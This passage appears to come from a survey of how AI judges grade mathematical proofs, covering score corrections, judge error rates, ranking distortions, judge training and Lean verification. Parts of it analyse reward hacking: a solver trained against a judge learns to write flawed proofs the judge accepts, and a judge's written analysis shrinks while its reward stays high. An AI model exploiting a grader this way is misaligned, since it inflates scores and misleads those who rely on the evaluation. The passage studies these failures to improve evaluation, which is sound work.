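| Solver | Undergraduate: published | Corrected | Qualifying exam: published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 64.5 | 77 | 48.9 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 68 | 40.0 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 61 | 40.0 | 39 |
| GPT-5.5-high | 53.3 | 59 | 46.1 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 59 | 26.7 | 18 |
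| Kimi-K2.6 | 48.0 | 51 | 20.0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 49 | 17.8 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 46 | 28.9 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0 | 39 | 33.5 | 29 |
| Intern-S2-Preview | 27.0 | 19 | 16.7 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 9 | 2.2 | −20 |

The correction raises scores above about 42% and lowers scores below that. GPT-5.5-xhigh gains 12 points on the undergraduate problems, but gpt-oss-120b gets a negative pass rate on the qualifying-exam problems, which is impossible.

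The published score of 2.2% for gpt-oss-120b means the judge passed one proof out of 45. If the judge accepted 15% of this solver's flawed proofs, it should have passed about seven even if every proof was flawed, and the chance of it passing one or none would be below 1%. Its false acceptance rate on these proofs must therefore be well under 15%.

The likely reason is that the held-out proofs came from VerifierBench, for which Kong and colleagues selected difficult cases. A weak solver's attempts at doctoral problems probably contain mistakes that are much easier to spot, so error rates measured on the selected cases don't carry over to every solver.

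This also undermines the 77% for GPT-5.5-xhigh. If the judge accepted only 5% of this solver's flawed proofs and rejected only 5% of its valid ones, the corrected score would be 66%. If it accepted 2% of the flawed proofs and still rejected 20.6% of the valid ones, the corrected score would be 81%.

Even if the rates carried over, 94 proofs would be too few to measure them well. The published percentages are consistent with correct verdicts on 27 of 34 valid proofs and 51 of 60 flawed ones. With those counts, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 96% for the corrected score. Most of the interval's width comes from the 34 valid proofs. The correction shows that the published score could be wrong by ten points or more, but it doesn't give a reliable replacement.

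### When does a ranking change?

A judge with the same a and r for every solver multiplies the true difference between any two solvers' scores by J. As long as J is positive, the solvers stay in the same order, but sampling error can more easily hide or reverse the smaller differences. In QEDBench, experts passed 41 percentage points more of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs than of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's. Applying Llama 4 Maverick's overall error rates to both solvers would shrink that difference to about 9 points.

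Rankings can change systematically when the judge's error rates depend on which solver wrote the proof. Suppose experts pass 70% of solver A's proofs and 60% of solver B's, and the judge wrongly rejects 10% of valid proofs from each. If the judge accepts 20% of A's flawed proofs but 50% of B's, because B's mistakes are harder to see, A scores 69% and B scores 74%.

QEDBench has evidence of such a difference. The next table shows how far each judge's pass rate was above the experts', in percentage points, for GPT-5 Pro and for the other four solvers on average. The "expected" columns show what the gap would have been if the judge's overall error rates had applied equally to every solver. All the figures are calculated from published pass rates and error rates.

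| Judge | GPT-5 Pro: expected | GPT-5 Pro: actual | Other four: expected | Other four: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | +2 | +12.5 | +7 | +5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | +12 | +6 | +3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +15 | +17 | +24 | +24 |

GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 favoured the solver GPT-5 Pro far more than their overall error rates would predict. Llama 4 Maverick, the worst judge, treated it almost the same as the other solvers. A judge with lower error rates can therefore distort a ranking more than one that accepts nearly everything.

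Experts placed Gemini 3.0 Pro first, 9.6 points ahead of GPT-5 Pro. As a judge, GPT-5.2 Pro raised the pass rates of the four solvers other than GPT-5 Pro by an average of 5 points. If it had raised Gemini's by that much, Gemini's lead would have shrunk to about 2 points. Gemini's gain was probably small, since the experts gave its proofs an average score of 0.91 and GPT-5.2 Pro gave them 0.93. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that a solver's apparent ability can change dramatically with the choice of judge, and recommend combining several judges. That would help only partly here, because all seven judges passed at least half of GPT-5 Pro's flawed proofs.

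A judge whose error rate varies by subject can also change a ranking, even if all solvers face the same problems. For example, a benchmark might have 50 problems in algebra and 50 in combinatorics, and a judge that accepts every valid proof but also accepts 10% of flawed proofs in algebra and 60% in combinatorics. If solver A proves 40 of the algebra results and 20 of the combinatorics ones, and solver B does the reverse, experts would give both 60%. The judge would give A 79% and B 69%, because most of A's failures are in combinatorics, where the judge accepts more flawed proofs. Real solvers can be this uneven. In QEDBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved every result in differential equations but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics.

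Style could have the same effect if one solver writes denser or more confident proofs than another. The correlations with LaTeX density in QEDBench were small, so style probably matters mainly when two solvers are nearly tied.

### When a correction makes the ranking worse

Applying the same correction to different models' scores can make a wrong ranking look more certain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) checked AI judges' verdicts against the answer key for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge Mistral Large scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen.

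Mistral Large was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38. When Fiedler applied one shared Rogan–Gladen correction to both models, Gemma's apparent deficit grew to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49, because dividing by J magnified the judge's bias along with the real difference. Using the judge's separate error rates for each model removed this misleadingly clear deficit, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

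A difference in J between two models is therefore a useful warning, but a small difference doesn't guarantee a safe comparison. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost exactly tied, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

Lee and colleagues had better results with the same formula when they estimated win rates on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The formula reduced the bias for all six models they tested, and where the raw verdicts had distorted the ranking, it brought the ranking closer to the users'. But they estimated the judge's error rates separately for each model, using a tenth of that model's comparisons. Together, the two studies are evidence for estimating error rates separately for each model instead of using the same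 rates for all of them.

### Training and testing with the same judge

Grading errors are most dangerous when the judge that scores a benchmark also supplied a solver's training reward, because training may have taught the solver which flaws the judge misses. Suppose half of a solver's proofs are valid both before and after training, and the judge always rejects 20% of the valid ones. Before training, the judge accepts 15% of the flawed proofs, so the solver scores 47.5%. If the solver learns to write flawed proofs that the judge accepts 60% of the time, its score rises to 70%, even though it produces no more valid proofs than before.

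The Rogan–Gladen correction would then make the estimate less accurate. With the old error rates, it turns the 70% into (0.70 − 0.15)/0.65, or about 85%, when the true rate is still 50%. Detecting this error would require expert grades of proofs written after training.

Using a different judge for evaluation than for training is safer only if the two judges make different errors. A model closely related to the training judge may miss the same flaws, but so may an unrelated one. For example, two separate sets of judges overestimated the Nvidia system's olympiad score by the same amount. QED-Nano's results are subject to a milder form of this risk because Gemini 3 Pro was used in both training and evaluation.

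ProverBench's judge also overlaps with what it grades. It was trained from Intern-S2-Preview, one of the ranked solvers, on other proofs of the benchmark's problems. Neither overlap appears to have helped Intern-S2-Preview, which ranks second to last on both sets. But training on these problems may make the judge more accurate on them than on new ones. If a developer trained a solver with this judge as the reward and then reported the solver's ProverBench score, that score would be hard to trust.

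A judge doesn't always favour models from its own family. Gemma 4 31B, one of Fiedler's judges and a newer relative of Gemma 3, also wrongly ranked Gemma 3 below Qwen. The only way to find out whether a judge favours a related model is to compare its grades with experts' grades on each solver's proofs.

### Combining a few expert grades with many automated ones

A method called prediction-powered inference can correct the average with a small expert-graded sample, without estimating a and r. The judge grades every proof, and experts grade a random sample of the same proofs. Suppose the judge passes 74% of all the proofs. In the sample, it passes 75% and the experts pass 68%. The judge's pass rate is 7 points too high in the sample, so the corrected pass rate for all the proofs is 74 − 7 = 67%.

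If the judge is unreliable, subtracting its full error adds noise. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the experts' rate and adds only part of the difference between the judge's two pass rates:

estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all proofs − judge's rate in the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 68 + 0.6 × (74 − 75) = 67.4%. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and λ falls towards zero as J does. The estimate therefore ignores a useless judge, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction would divide by a number close to zero.

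The table shows roughly how many expert grades are needed per solver for a 95% interval of ±5 percentage points. It assumes that experts would pass 67.7% of the proofs, as in QEDBench, and that the judge has graded enough proofs that only the expert sample adds uncertainty. The numbers are calculated from the standard variance formulas.

| Method | Judge with GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates | Judge with a = r = 0.05 |
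|---|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | 336 | 336 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 274 | 76 |
| PPI++ | 228 | 71 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 708 | 90 |

With a judge like GPT-5.2 Pro, PPI++ saves about a third of the expert work. At QEDBench's pace of 45 minutes per proof, experts would spend 171 hours grading instead of 252. With the same judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction needs more than twice as many expert grades as using no judge. With a much better judge, either method saves most of the expert work.

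Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to work better than using the same number of human labels to grade the answers directly. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. They also give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the interval to a total width of 10 points, but this is partly because the corrected pass rate is zero and a pass rate can't be negative.

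The main advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that one set of error rates can serve many solvers. Using the same 708 grades for five solvers would require less grading than collecting 228 for each, or 1,140 in total. But this works only if the judge's error rates are the same for all five, and QEDBench suggests that they differ between solvers.

Prediction-powered inference requires the expert-graded sample to resemble the proofs whose pass rate is being corrected. Suppose experts had graded an older set in which half the proofs were valid, while 80% of the new ones are. With GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates, the judge's pass rate would be 14.6 points too high on the old set but only about half a point too high on the new one. Subtracting 14.6 from the new pass rate of 80.6% would give 66%, instead of the true 80%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the right answer here, because only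 the mix of proofs has changed and the error rates haven't.

A random sample of each solver's proofs avoids both problems. If the judge's accuracy varies within one solver's output, a method from *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) can help. It includes the judge's error rates in the estimate, and one version treats groups of outputs separately. For proofs, the groups could be mathematical subjects, though each would need its own expert grades.

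Correcting a benchmark score with expert grades can't make it more accurate than those grades. If the experts wrongly fail 5% of valid proofs, the corrected pass rate contains the same error.

### What should a benchmark report disclose?

Fiedler proposes a checklist for researchers whose results depend on AI judges. They should state whether scores are raw or corrected and, if corrected, how. They should report the judge's error rates and J with intervals and, when comparing models, the difference in J. They should also explain what their intervals cover, because an interval that reflects only the choice of test problems leaves out uncertainty about the judge.

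A report on a proof benchmark should name the exact version of the judge and give its prompt, the pass threshold and how many times it checks each proof. It should also say how many valid and flawed proofs the experts graded, how the researchers selected them, and how often two experts agreed. The judge's error rates for each solver matter more than its overall rate. Readers also need to know whether the judge or a closely related model was used to train a solver, write the marking schemes or select the problems.

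When J is low or differs a lot between solvers, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable result. Small leads are uncertain even with a perfect judge. GPT-5.5-xhigh's undergraduate score on ProverBench is 5.5 points above Claude Opus 4.8's, but with 200 problems, the 95% interval for that difference is about ±9.5 points if we treat the two results as independent. Comparing the solvers problem by problem could narrow the interval. Without that comparison, a leaderboard should list the two as tied.

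## What brings automated grades closer to expert grades?

Expert grades can correct a benchmark's average score, but not the individual rewards a judge has already given in training. A more accurate judge would improve both. Researchers have tried giving judges more material, asking them several times in different ways, training them on expert annotations and having them check proofs in smaller pieces. Each method has improved grades in some tests, mostly on olympiad proofs by solvers that never trained against the judge.

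### Reference solutions and marking schemes

An AI judge grades much better when it has a description of what a good proof should contain. Ma and colleagues measured this with ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 145 competition problems. Three experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7. More than one expert graded 41% of the proofs, and those grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The experts settled larger differences by discussion.

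The table shows the mean absolute error of six judges, in points, depending on what they received besides the problem and the proof.

| Judge | Nothing else | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
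| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the reference solution did. Only o3 did better with both than with the scheme alone, although several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

With both documents, o3's scores went from 0.92 points too high on average to 0.01 too low. The documents lowered its scores for bad proofs and raised them for good ones, so they did more than make it stricter. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which o3's scores with and without the documents differed most. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental logical error. For one Putnam problem, o3 without the documents rated a proof essentially correct and gave it 7. With them, it gave the proof 1 because a key inequality fails when certain numbers exceed 1 in absolute value.

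Part of the gain depends on the judge and the experts using the same marking scheme. o3's error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 with a new scheme that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from the same prompt, and to 1.20 with one that o3 wrote. With the reference solution alone, the error was 1.33, so changing the scheme removed between half and two thirds of the original scheme's benefit. The new schemes may have been just as reasonable, but they allocated points differently. QEDBench's rubric experiment has the same problem.

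Ma and colleagues' final judge, ProofGrader, is o3 given both documents and instructed to credit valid alternative approaches. It takes the median score of five runs, which lowered the average error only from 0.98 for a single run to 0.93. Asking o3 to list a proof's errors before scoring made its grades slightly worse, but helped the weaker o4-mini.

ProofGrader was within one point of the experts on 77.7% of the proofs, compared with 87.5% agreement between two experts. It gave some solutions almost no credit because of a false start, even though a valid proof followed. It gave too much credit to one elaborate argument about paths that lacked a proof that the paths don't cross. The experts could consult an AI-written assessment while grading, which may have brought their grades closer to the AI judges'.

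### Do judges with a reference solution need to be expensive?

Grayzel had three inexpensive open models grade the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench using a reference solution but no problem-specific marking scheme. Human graders had passed 34.1% of these proofs. The table includes two ways of combining the three verdicts. Recall is the share of valid proofs that the judge passes, or 1 − r. The false acceptance rates are calculated from the published figures.

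| Judge or rule | Same verdict as humans | Precision | Recall | False acceptance (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 0.815 | 0.812 | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 0.716 | 0.889 | 18% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 0.640 | 0.953 | 28% |
| Pass if at least two models pass | 86.3% | 0.744 | 0.912 | 16% |
| Pass if all three models pass | 87.9% | 0.855 | 0.777 | 7% |
| Fail every proof | 65.9% | – | 0 | 0% |

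A rule that fails every proof agrees with the human graders 65.9% of the time, so an agreement rate of 87% or 88% is a real and inexpensive improvement, but a smaller one than it sounds. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human graders 85.1% of the time, averaged over four runs. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time in one run and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. Grading one proof cost $0.0016 with GPT-OSS-120B and $0.162 with Claude.

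Requiring all three models to pass a proof, instead of two, removed 62 false acceptances but added 46 false rejections. Balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 87.5% to 85.5%. The stricter rule can still be useful for a training reward, where false acceptances do more harm, but it doesn't make the panel better at telling valid proofs from flawed ones.

The tradeoff was worse on ProofBench, where the stricter rule raised precision from 0.786 to 0.887 but lowered recall from 0.819 to 0.585, so the panel rejected about two in five valid proofs. The ranking of the individual models also reversed. Gemma, the worst of the three on IMO-GradingBench, had the highest Cohen's kappa on ProofBench, and DeepSeek went from best to worst. The best cheap judge for one set of proofs may therefore not be the best for another.

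Grayzel had no condition without the reference solution and claims no transfer to grading without one.

### Asking different questions about the same proof

Without a reference solution, a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. After finding how much one strict prompt could reduce accuracy, Naik and colleagues took advantage of this sensitivity by combining the verdicts from several prompts.

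Prompts designed to find errors are too strict to use alone. In one study, such prompts made GPT-OSS-120B reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. The study therefore used a coding agent to search for a set of prompts and a voting rule that worked well on both valid and flawed proofs, with 200 olympiad proofs for tuning and another 400 for choosing among the best candidates.

The resulting method calls the judge twelve times. Five calls use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a different prompt. For example, one checks whether the proof verifies the conditions of every theorem it uses, and another compares what the proof establishes with what the problem requires. A proof passes if at least eight of the twelve calls accept it.

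Voting can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose each of the twelve calls accepts 80% of valid proofs and 40% of flawed ones, and the calls make independent errors. If a proof needs at least eight acceptances to pass, 93% of valid proofs would pass but only 6% of flawed ones. Real calls share many errors, so the gain is smaller.

Across three sets of olympiad proofs, the method raised the open models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and their self-consistency by up to 15.9 points. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B reached 85.2% balanced accuracy, and its three runs agreed on 92.0% of proofs, up from 76.8%. The prompts were tuned only for GPT-OSS-120B but also helped other models, so the models share some of the weaknesses that the prompts correct.

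Naik and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came only from making more calls. Running the best single prompt twelve times did not match the varied set of prompts, even when they chose the voting threshold afterwards to favor it. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt worked no better than an ordinary prompt, so the judge has to consider the different questions separately.

On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the twelve calls accepted about 14% of flawed proofs and rejected about 14% of valid ones. In Grayzel's study, a single call with a reference solution accepted 18% of flawed proofs and rejected 11% of valid ones. The two studies used different pass thresholds and settings, and the prompts had been tuned partly on this benchmark. Still, asking varied questions may provide much of the benefit of a reference solution on olympiad problems. At Grayzel's prices, the twelve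 calls would cost about two cents per proof.

### Training a judge on expert annotations

Evidence on university-level mathematics comes from AutoVerifier, the judge that Kong and colleagues trained to score ProverBench. They used the 94 held-out proofs to test each change to its training. The table shows percentages.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
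| Intern-S2-Preview, before this training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Trained with a reward for the verdict | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Trained with a reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| With more expert-annotated proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs added | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| With unanimous acceptance in eight passes | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
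| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for comparison | 65.0 | 75.8 | 69.9 |

Rewarding the judge for its reasons as well as its verdict added 2.6 points. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier serves a similar purpose, but here the reward came from comparing the judge's reasons with an expert's notes, as VerifierBench does.

More expert annotations then made the judge worse overall. Kong and colleagues had asked the experts to annotate difficult cases, most of which were flawed, and the judge learned to reject too often, accepting only 56.8% of valid proofs.

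Repaired proofs brought the largest gain, raising balanced F1 by 12.7 points. The original solvers revised their flawed proofs using the experts' suggested corrections, and the team kept about 1,200 revisions that strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 passed. The balance of good and flawed examples evidently mattered as much as their number. But AI judges, not experts, decided which repairs were valid, so AutoVerifier learned to accept any flawed repairs that those judges missed.

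AutoVerifier's final result is 11.5 points above GPT-5.5-xhigh's, but the comparison may be unfair. Kong and colleagues state that only their pipeline receives the reference solution. If that was also true in this test, part of AutoVerifier's lead comes from the reference solution rather than from training. The test set is also small, so each valid proof changes the acceptance rate by about 3 points.

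At QEDBench's pace, producing the roughly 2,000 expert annotations would take 1,500 hours.

### Why do eight passes remove so few errors?

AutoVerifier accepts a proof only if all eight of its separate passes accept it. The rule comes from *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*. A single pass accepted 81.4% of the valid proofs. If the passes made independent errors, the probability that all eight would accept a valid proof would be

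0.814⁸ ≈ 0.19.

The judge would then reject about four in five valid proofs. It actually accepted 79.4%, almost as many as in a single pass.

AutoVerifier's passes also mostly repeat the same verdict on flawed proofs, whether that verdict is right or wrong. A single pass accepted 23% of these proofs. If the passes were independent, all eight would accept a flawed proof about once in 130,000 cases (0.23⁸), but AutoVerifier accepted 15%.

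A single pass accepted 23% of the flawed proofs, while 15% passed all eight times. Requiring a proof to pass every time therefore removed about a third of the false acceptances. The rest came from proofs that the judge accepted on every pass. These fractions are rough because the test had only about 60 flawed proofs, so the 8-point difference amounts to about five proofs.

The errors that remain are the repeatable ones, which are the most dangerous for training.

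Grading a proof repeatedly can help more when the judge is inconsistent. In Grayzel's study, accepting a proof only if GPT-OSS-120B passed it in three separate runs raised the model's agreement with the humans from 85.1% to 88.8%, on nearly the same sample. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already stricter, gained much less from the same rule.

### Can agreement between models replace expert labels?

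Shared errors also limit the use of unanimous AI verdicts as training labels. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such verdicts to reduce expert work. Three models judged each generated competition proof a total of five times, and the team kept a proof only if all five verdicts agreed. People then checked samples from 30 groups of proofs, where the proofs in each group shared a problem source, solver and generation method.

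The team discarded 12 of the 30 groups because too many AI labels differed from the human ones, so even when the models all agree, they are often wrong. In the 18 accepted groups, the AI labels matched human judgments 94.3% of the time on average. The checking took less than 100 hours, while the team estimated that labeling the whole training set by hand would take at least 1,200 hours.

Training on about 20,900 labelled proofs raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter judge from 72.5% to 82.4% on the team's own test of 238 proofs, and from 56.9% to 69.4% on ProofBench. The judge had no reference solution in either test. The unanimity rule excludes proofs on which the three models disagree, which may be the ones a judge most needs to learn from. If all three models miss the flaw in a proof, the rule keeps that proof and labels it as correct.

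The judge's reward depended only on its final verdict, which it could get right half the time by guessing. With GRPO's usual weighting, the judge's written analysis shrank to almost nothing while its reward still looked good. Yang and colleagues prevented this by changing how much a response's length affected training. They also withheld the reward when another model found that the analysis was repetitive or malformed.

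Comparing two small judges shows how specific such training can be. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, but one was trained on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs in the Open Proof Corpus and the other on the ProofVerifier data.

| Judge | Accuracy on the Open Proof Corpus | Accuracy on the ProofVerifier test |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Trained on the Open Proof Corpus | 82.0% | 64.6% |
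| Trained on ProofVerifier data | 75.7% | 76.8% |

Training on the Open Proof Corpus made the judge better on that corpus but worse than the original model on the other test. Training on the more varied ProofVerifier data improved its results on both. But when Yang and colleagues rewrote their test proofs in the style of a forum post, a textbook or a research article, the gain from training fell from 5.2 points to between 1.5 and 3.3. AutoVerifier's gain could also shrink on proofs outside its own benchmark, but nobody appears to have compared it with experts on such proofs.

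### Checking a proof in smaller pieces

A judge that rereads the same text tends to miss the same errors each time. One variant of pessimistic verification has the judge check the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. The judge rejects the proof as soon as it finds an error, so an obviously flawed proof may need only one check. Three rounds take at most seven checks, and n rounds take at most 2ⁿ − 1. This variant was more efficient than the two simpler ones in the paper, and its best results were higher.

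Sun's step-by-step judge, used on the 21 research-level proofs from the First Proof challenge, records what each step relies on. To mark a step as flawed, it must also identify a specific false statement or invalid inference, then check that objection again. It accepts a proof only if it has verified every step, and rejects it after five attempts without progress.

The table compares this procedure's results with those of simpler ones, all averaged over three trials. For an invalid proof, the judge also had to identify a step that was actually wrong.

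| Method | Valid proofs confirmed (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reading the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Codex 5.4, full step-by-step procedure | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The full procedure caught every invalid proof, but so would a judge that rejected everything. Compared with the much simpler method of reading one sentence at a time, it caught one more invalid proof but wrongly rejected one more valid proof, so its total was no higher. This difference is far too small to show that the record of sources and assumptions helps.

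Sun got better results with an even simpler method, asking Gemini 3.1 Pro to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". It classified all 21 proofs correctly. Sun suspects that Gemini had seen online discussions of the First Proof solutions during training. That may be right, but some of the same risk applies to the other models. Sun discarded runs with First Proof mentioned in the logs, but this check misses cases where a model uses memorized material without mentioning First Proof.

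The three valid proofs that the full procedure failed to confirm depended on unstated conventions. Two used a positive semidefinite matrix and divided by its diagonal entries. The general definition allows those entries to be zero, but specialists in this area usually assume they are positive. The third was the proof about a subgroup of a Lie group, which the judge confirmed when Sun supplied a reference solution and the original problem's conditions. A judge can therefore use a reference solution to identify which conventions it may assume, as well as which steps to look for.

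### Which gains carry over to university proofs and training?

The only measured gain at university level comes from AutoVerifier, which had a reference solution. Needing one isn't a serious limitation for textbook exercises or exam problems, because a correct proof usually exists. But a single reference proof doesn't establish how much a proof that takes a different approach may leave unjustified. A detailed rubric can address this, but it may not be enough. QEDBench's judges had one for every problem and still passed at least 38% of the flawed proofs. We can't tell how much the rubrics helped without testing the same judges with no rubric.

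None of these studies shows that a remedy works for university-level proofs without a reference solution. The twelve varied calls are a plausible candidate because they need neither a reference solution nor new training. However, their prompts are written for olympiads. The general prompt uses the rules of a competition coordinator, and another has special instructions for olympiad geometry and number theory. These prompts would need revision for subjects such as functional analysis, where conventions about standard theorems matter more.

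There is even less evidence on proofs optimised against a judge. In the closest test, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, then selected the proof for each problem that ProofGrader scored highest. Experts had graded all 464 proofs. The selected proofs averaged 4.14 out of 7 on the experts' grades, compared with 4.62 for the proofs the experts graded highest. When an o3 judge that only returned "correct" or "incorrect" was used to select proofs, the average was 2.48, partly because such a judge can't rank the proofs it accepts.

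Choosing the highest-scored of 16 proofs favours those that the judge overrates, so it is a mild test of how well the judge holds up under optimisation. ProofGrader did well on this test, but o3 wrote the proofs without any feedback from the judge. In reinforcement learning, selection happens at every step and changes what the solver writes next. Ma and colleagues have not trained a solver with ProofGrader.

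Even a judge that rarely accepts flawed proofs can be exploited. Grayzel's unanimous panel has a 7% false acceptance rate, so if its errors were independent, it would accept at least one of 16 flawed proofs about 68% of the time.

A judge's error can also rise as the solver improves. ProofGrader's average error was 0.43 points on proofs by two small models and 0.93 points on proofs by the stronger models in ProofBench. About 70% of the small models' proofs deserved no points.

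## Would formal proof checking make AI judges unnecessary?

All of these remedies leave the verdict to a language model. A formal proof checker such as Lean instead applies fixed rules of logic, so confident writing doesn't affect its verdict. Lean can replace AI judges if solvers write their proofs in its language. Ordinary written proofs must first be translated into Lean, and a person or a model still has to decide whether the translation matches the original.

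### What does Lean guarantee?

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. As Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*, the kernel doesn't rely on whoever wrote the proof, so the proof may come from an AI model or any other source. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

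If Lean's kernel accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from its definitions and Lean's axioms. The proof must be complete because a Lean file can compile with a placeholder where a proof should be. Lean has had a soundness bug, but a more common problem is a formal statement that does not match the intended theorem.

Lean can catch the kind of error made in the first section's proof about integrals, which used pointwise convergence where it needed uniform convergence. An AI judge can overlook the missing word "uniformly", but in Lean the two kinds of convergence are different statements, and a proof that has established only pointwise convergence can't go on to use uniform convergence.

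A faulty statement is harder to catch. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n of at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. But if a mistake makes a statement too easy to prove, Lean accepts the proof and nothing looks wrong.

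### Miranda's objection to grading written proofs

People use AI judges because they can't audit long arguments line by line, and Miranda points out that Lean makes that audit unnecessary. Once a theorem has a faithful formal statement, an AI agent can search for a proof and Lean's kernel can check it without taking any expert's time. The check also doesn't depend on a model's opinion, whereas AI judges can all be wrong at once, as they were about the Nvidia system's olympiad score. The only job left for a judge is to decide whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Miranda thinks benchmarks should measure that instead, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

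For a benchmark like QEDBench, experts would then have to check 272 statements instead of more than 1,300 proofs. According to Miranda, QEDBench does not use Lean because of the cost of annotation. That reason is now much weaker. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work, whereas in 2026 Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A group at Meta formalised large parts of 26 textbooks, whose material is closer to QEDBench's level. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can use to check their own papers.

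The system in *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) costs $1.55 per attempt when it works with the coding agent Claude Code. Four attempts at each of QEDBench's proofs would cost roughly $8,400, which is little compared with 1,000 hours of expert time. In training, however, one attempt at each proof in a step of 256 would cost about $400 at the same price, compared with 41 cents for the cheap AI judge in Grayzel's study.

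### How often do formal statements miss the meaning?

Jana and colleagues tested translation into Lean on 771 theorems with long proofs. Of these, 700 came from the library of an older proof checker and 71 from a textbook on mathematical logic. Each system had four attempts per theorem. The table shows how often at least one attempt compiled and how often at least one gave a complete proof of the right theorem.

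| System | Compiles | Complete proof of the right theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Codex with AIProver | 98.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 100% | 79.8% |
| AIProver alone | 94.8% | 36.7% |

AIProver nearly doubled Claude Code's success rate. But on one theorem in five, all four attempts failed, even though Lean had accepted at least one file for every theorem. Results ranged from 95.0% in ring and group theory to 70.7% in logic and related subjects. These figures also depend on AI judges, because two frontier models decided whether each Lean theorem stated the intended result. They may overstate how well the system would work in practice, since a user would have to pick out the faithful version from the four attempts.

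*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when nobody checks that a Lean statement matches the original problem. In its full pipeline, one model solves a problem, another writes the problem and answer as a Lean statement, an AI judge compares that statement with the original problem, and a third model tries to prove it. This pipeline solved all 93 short-answer competition problems in the test, while the small model K2-Horizon-7B solved 74% of them on its own.

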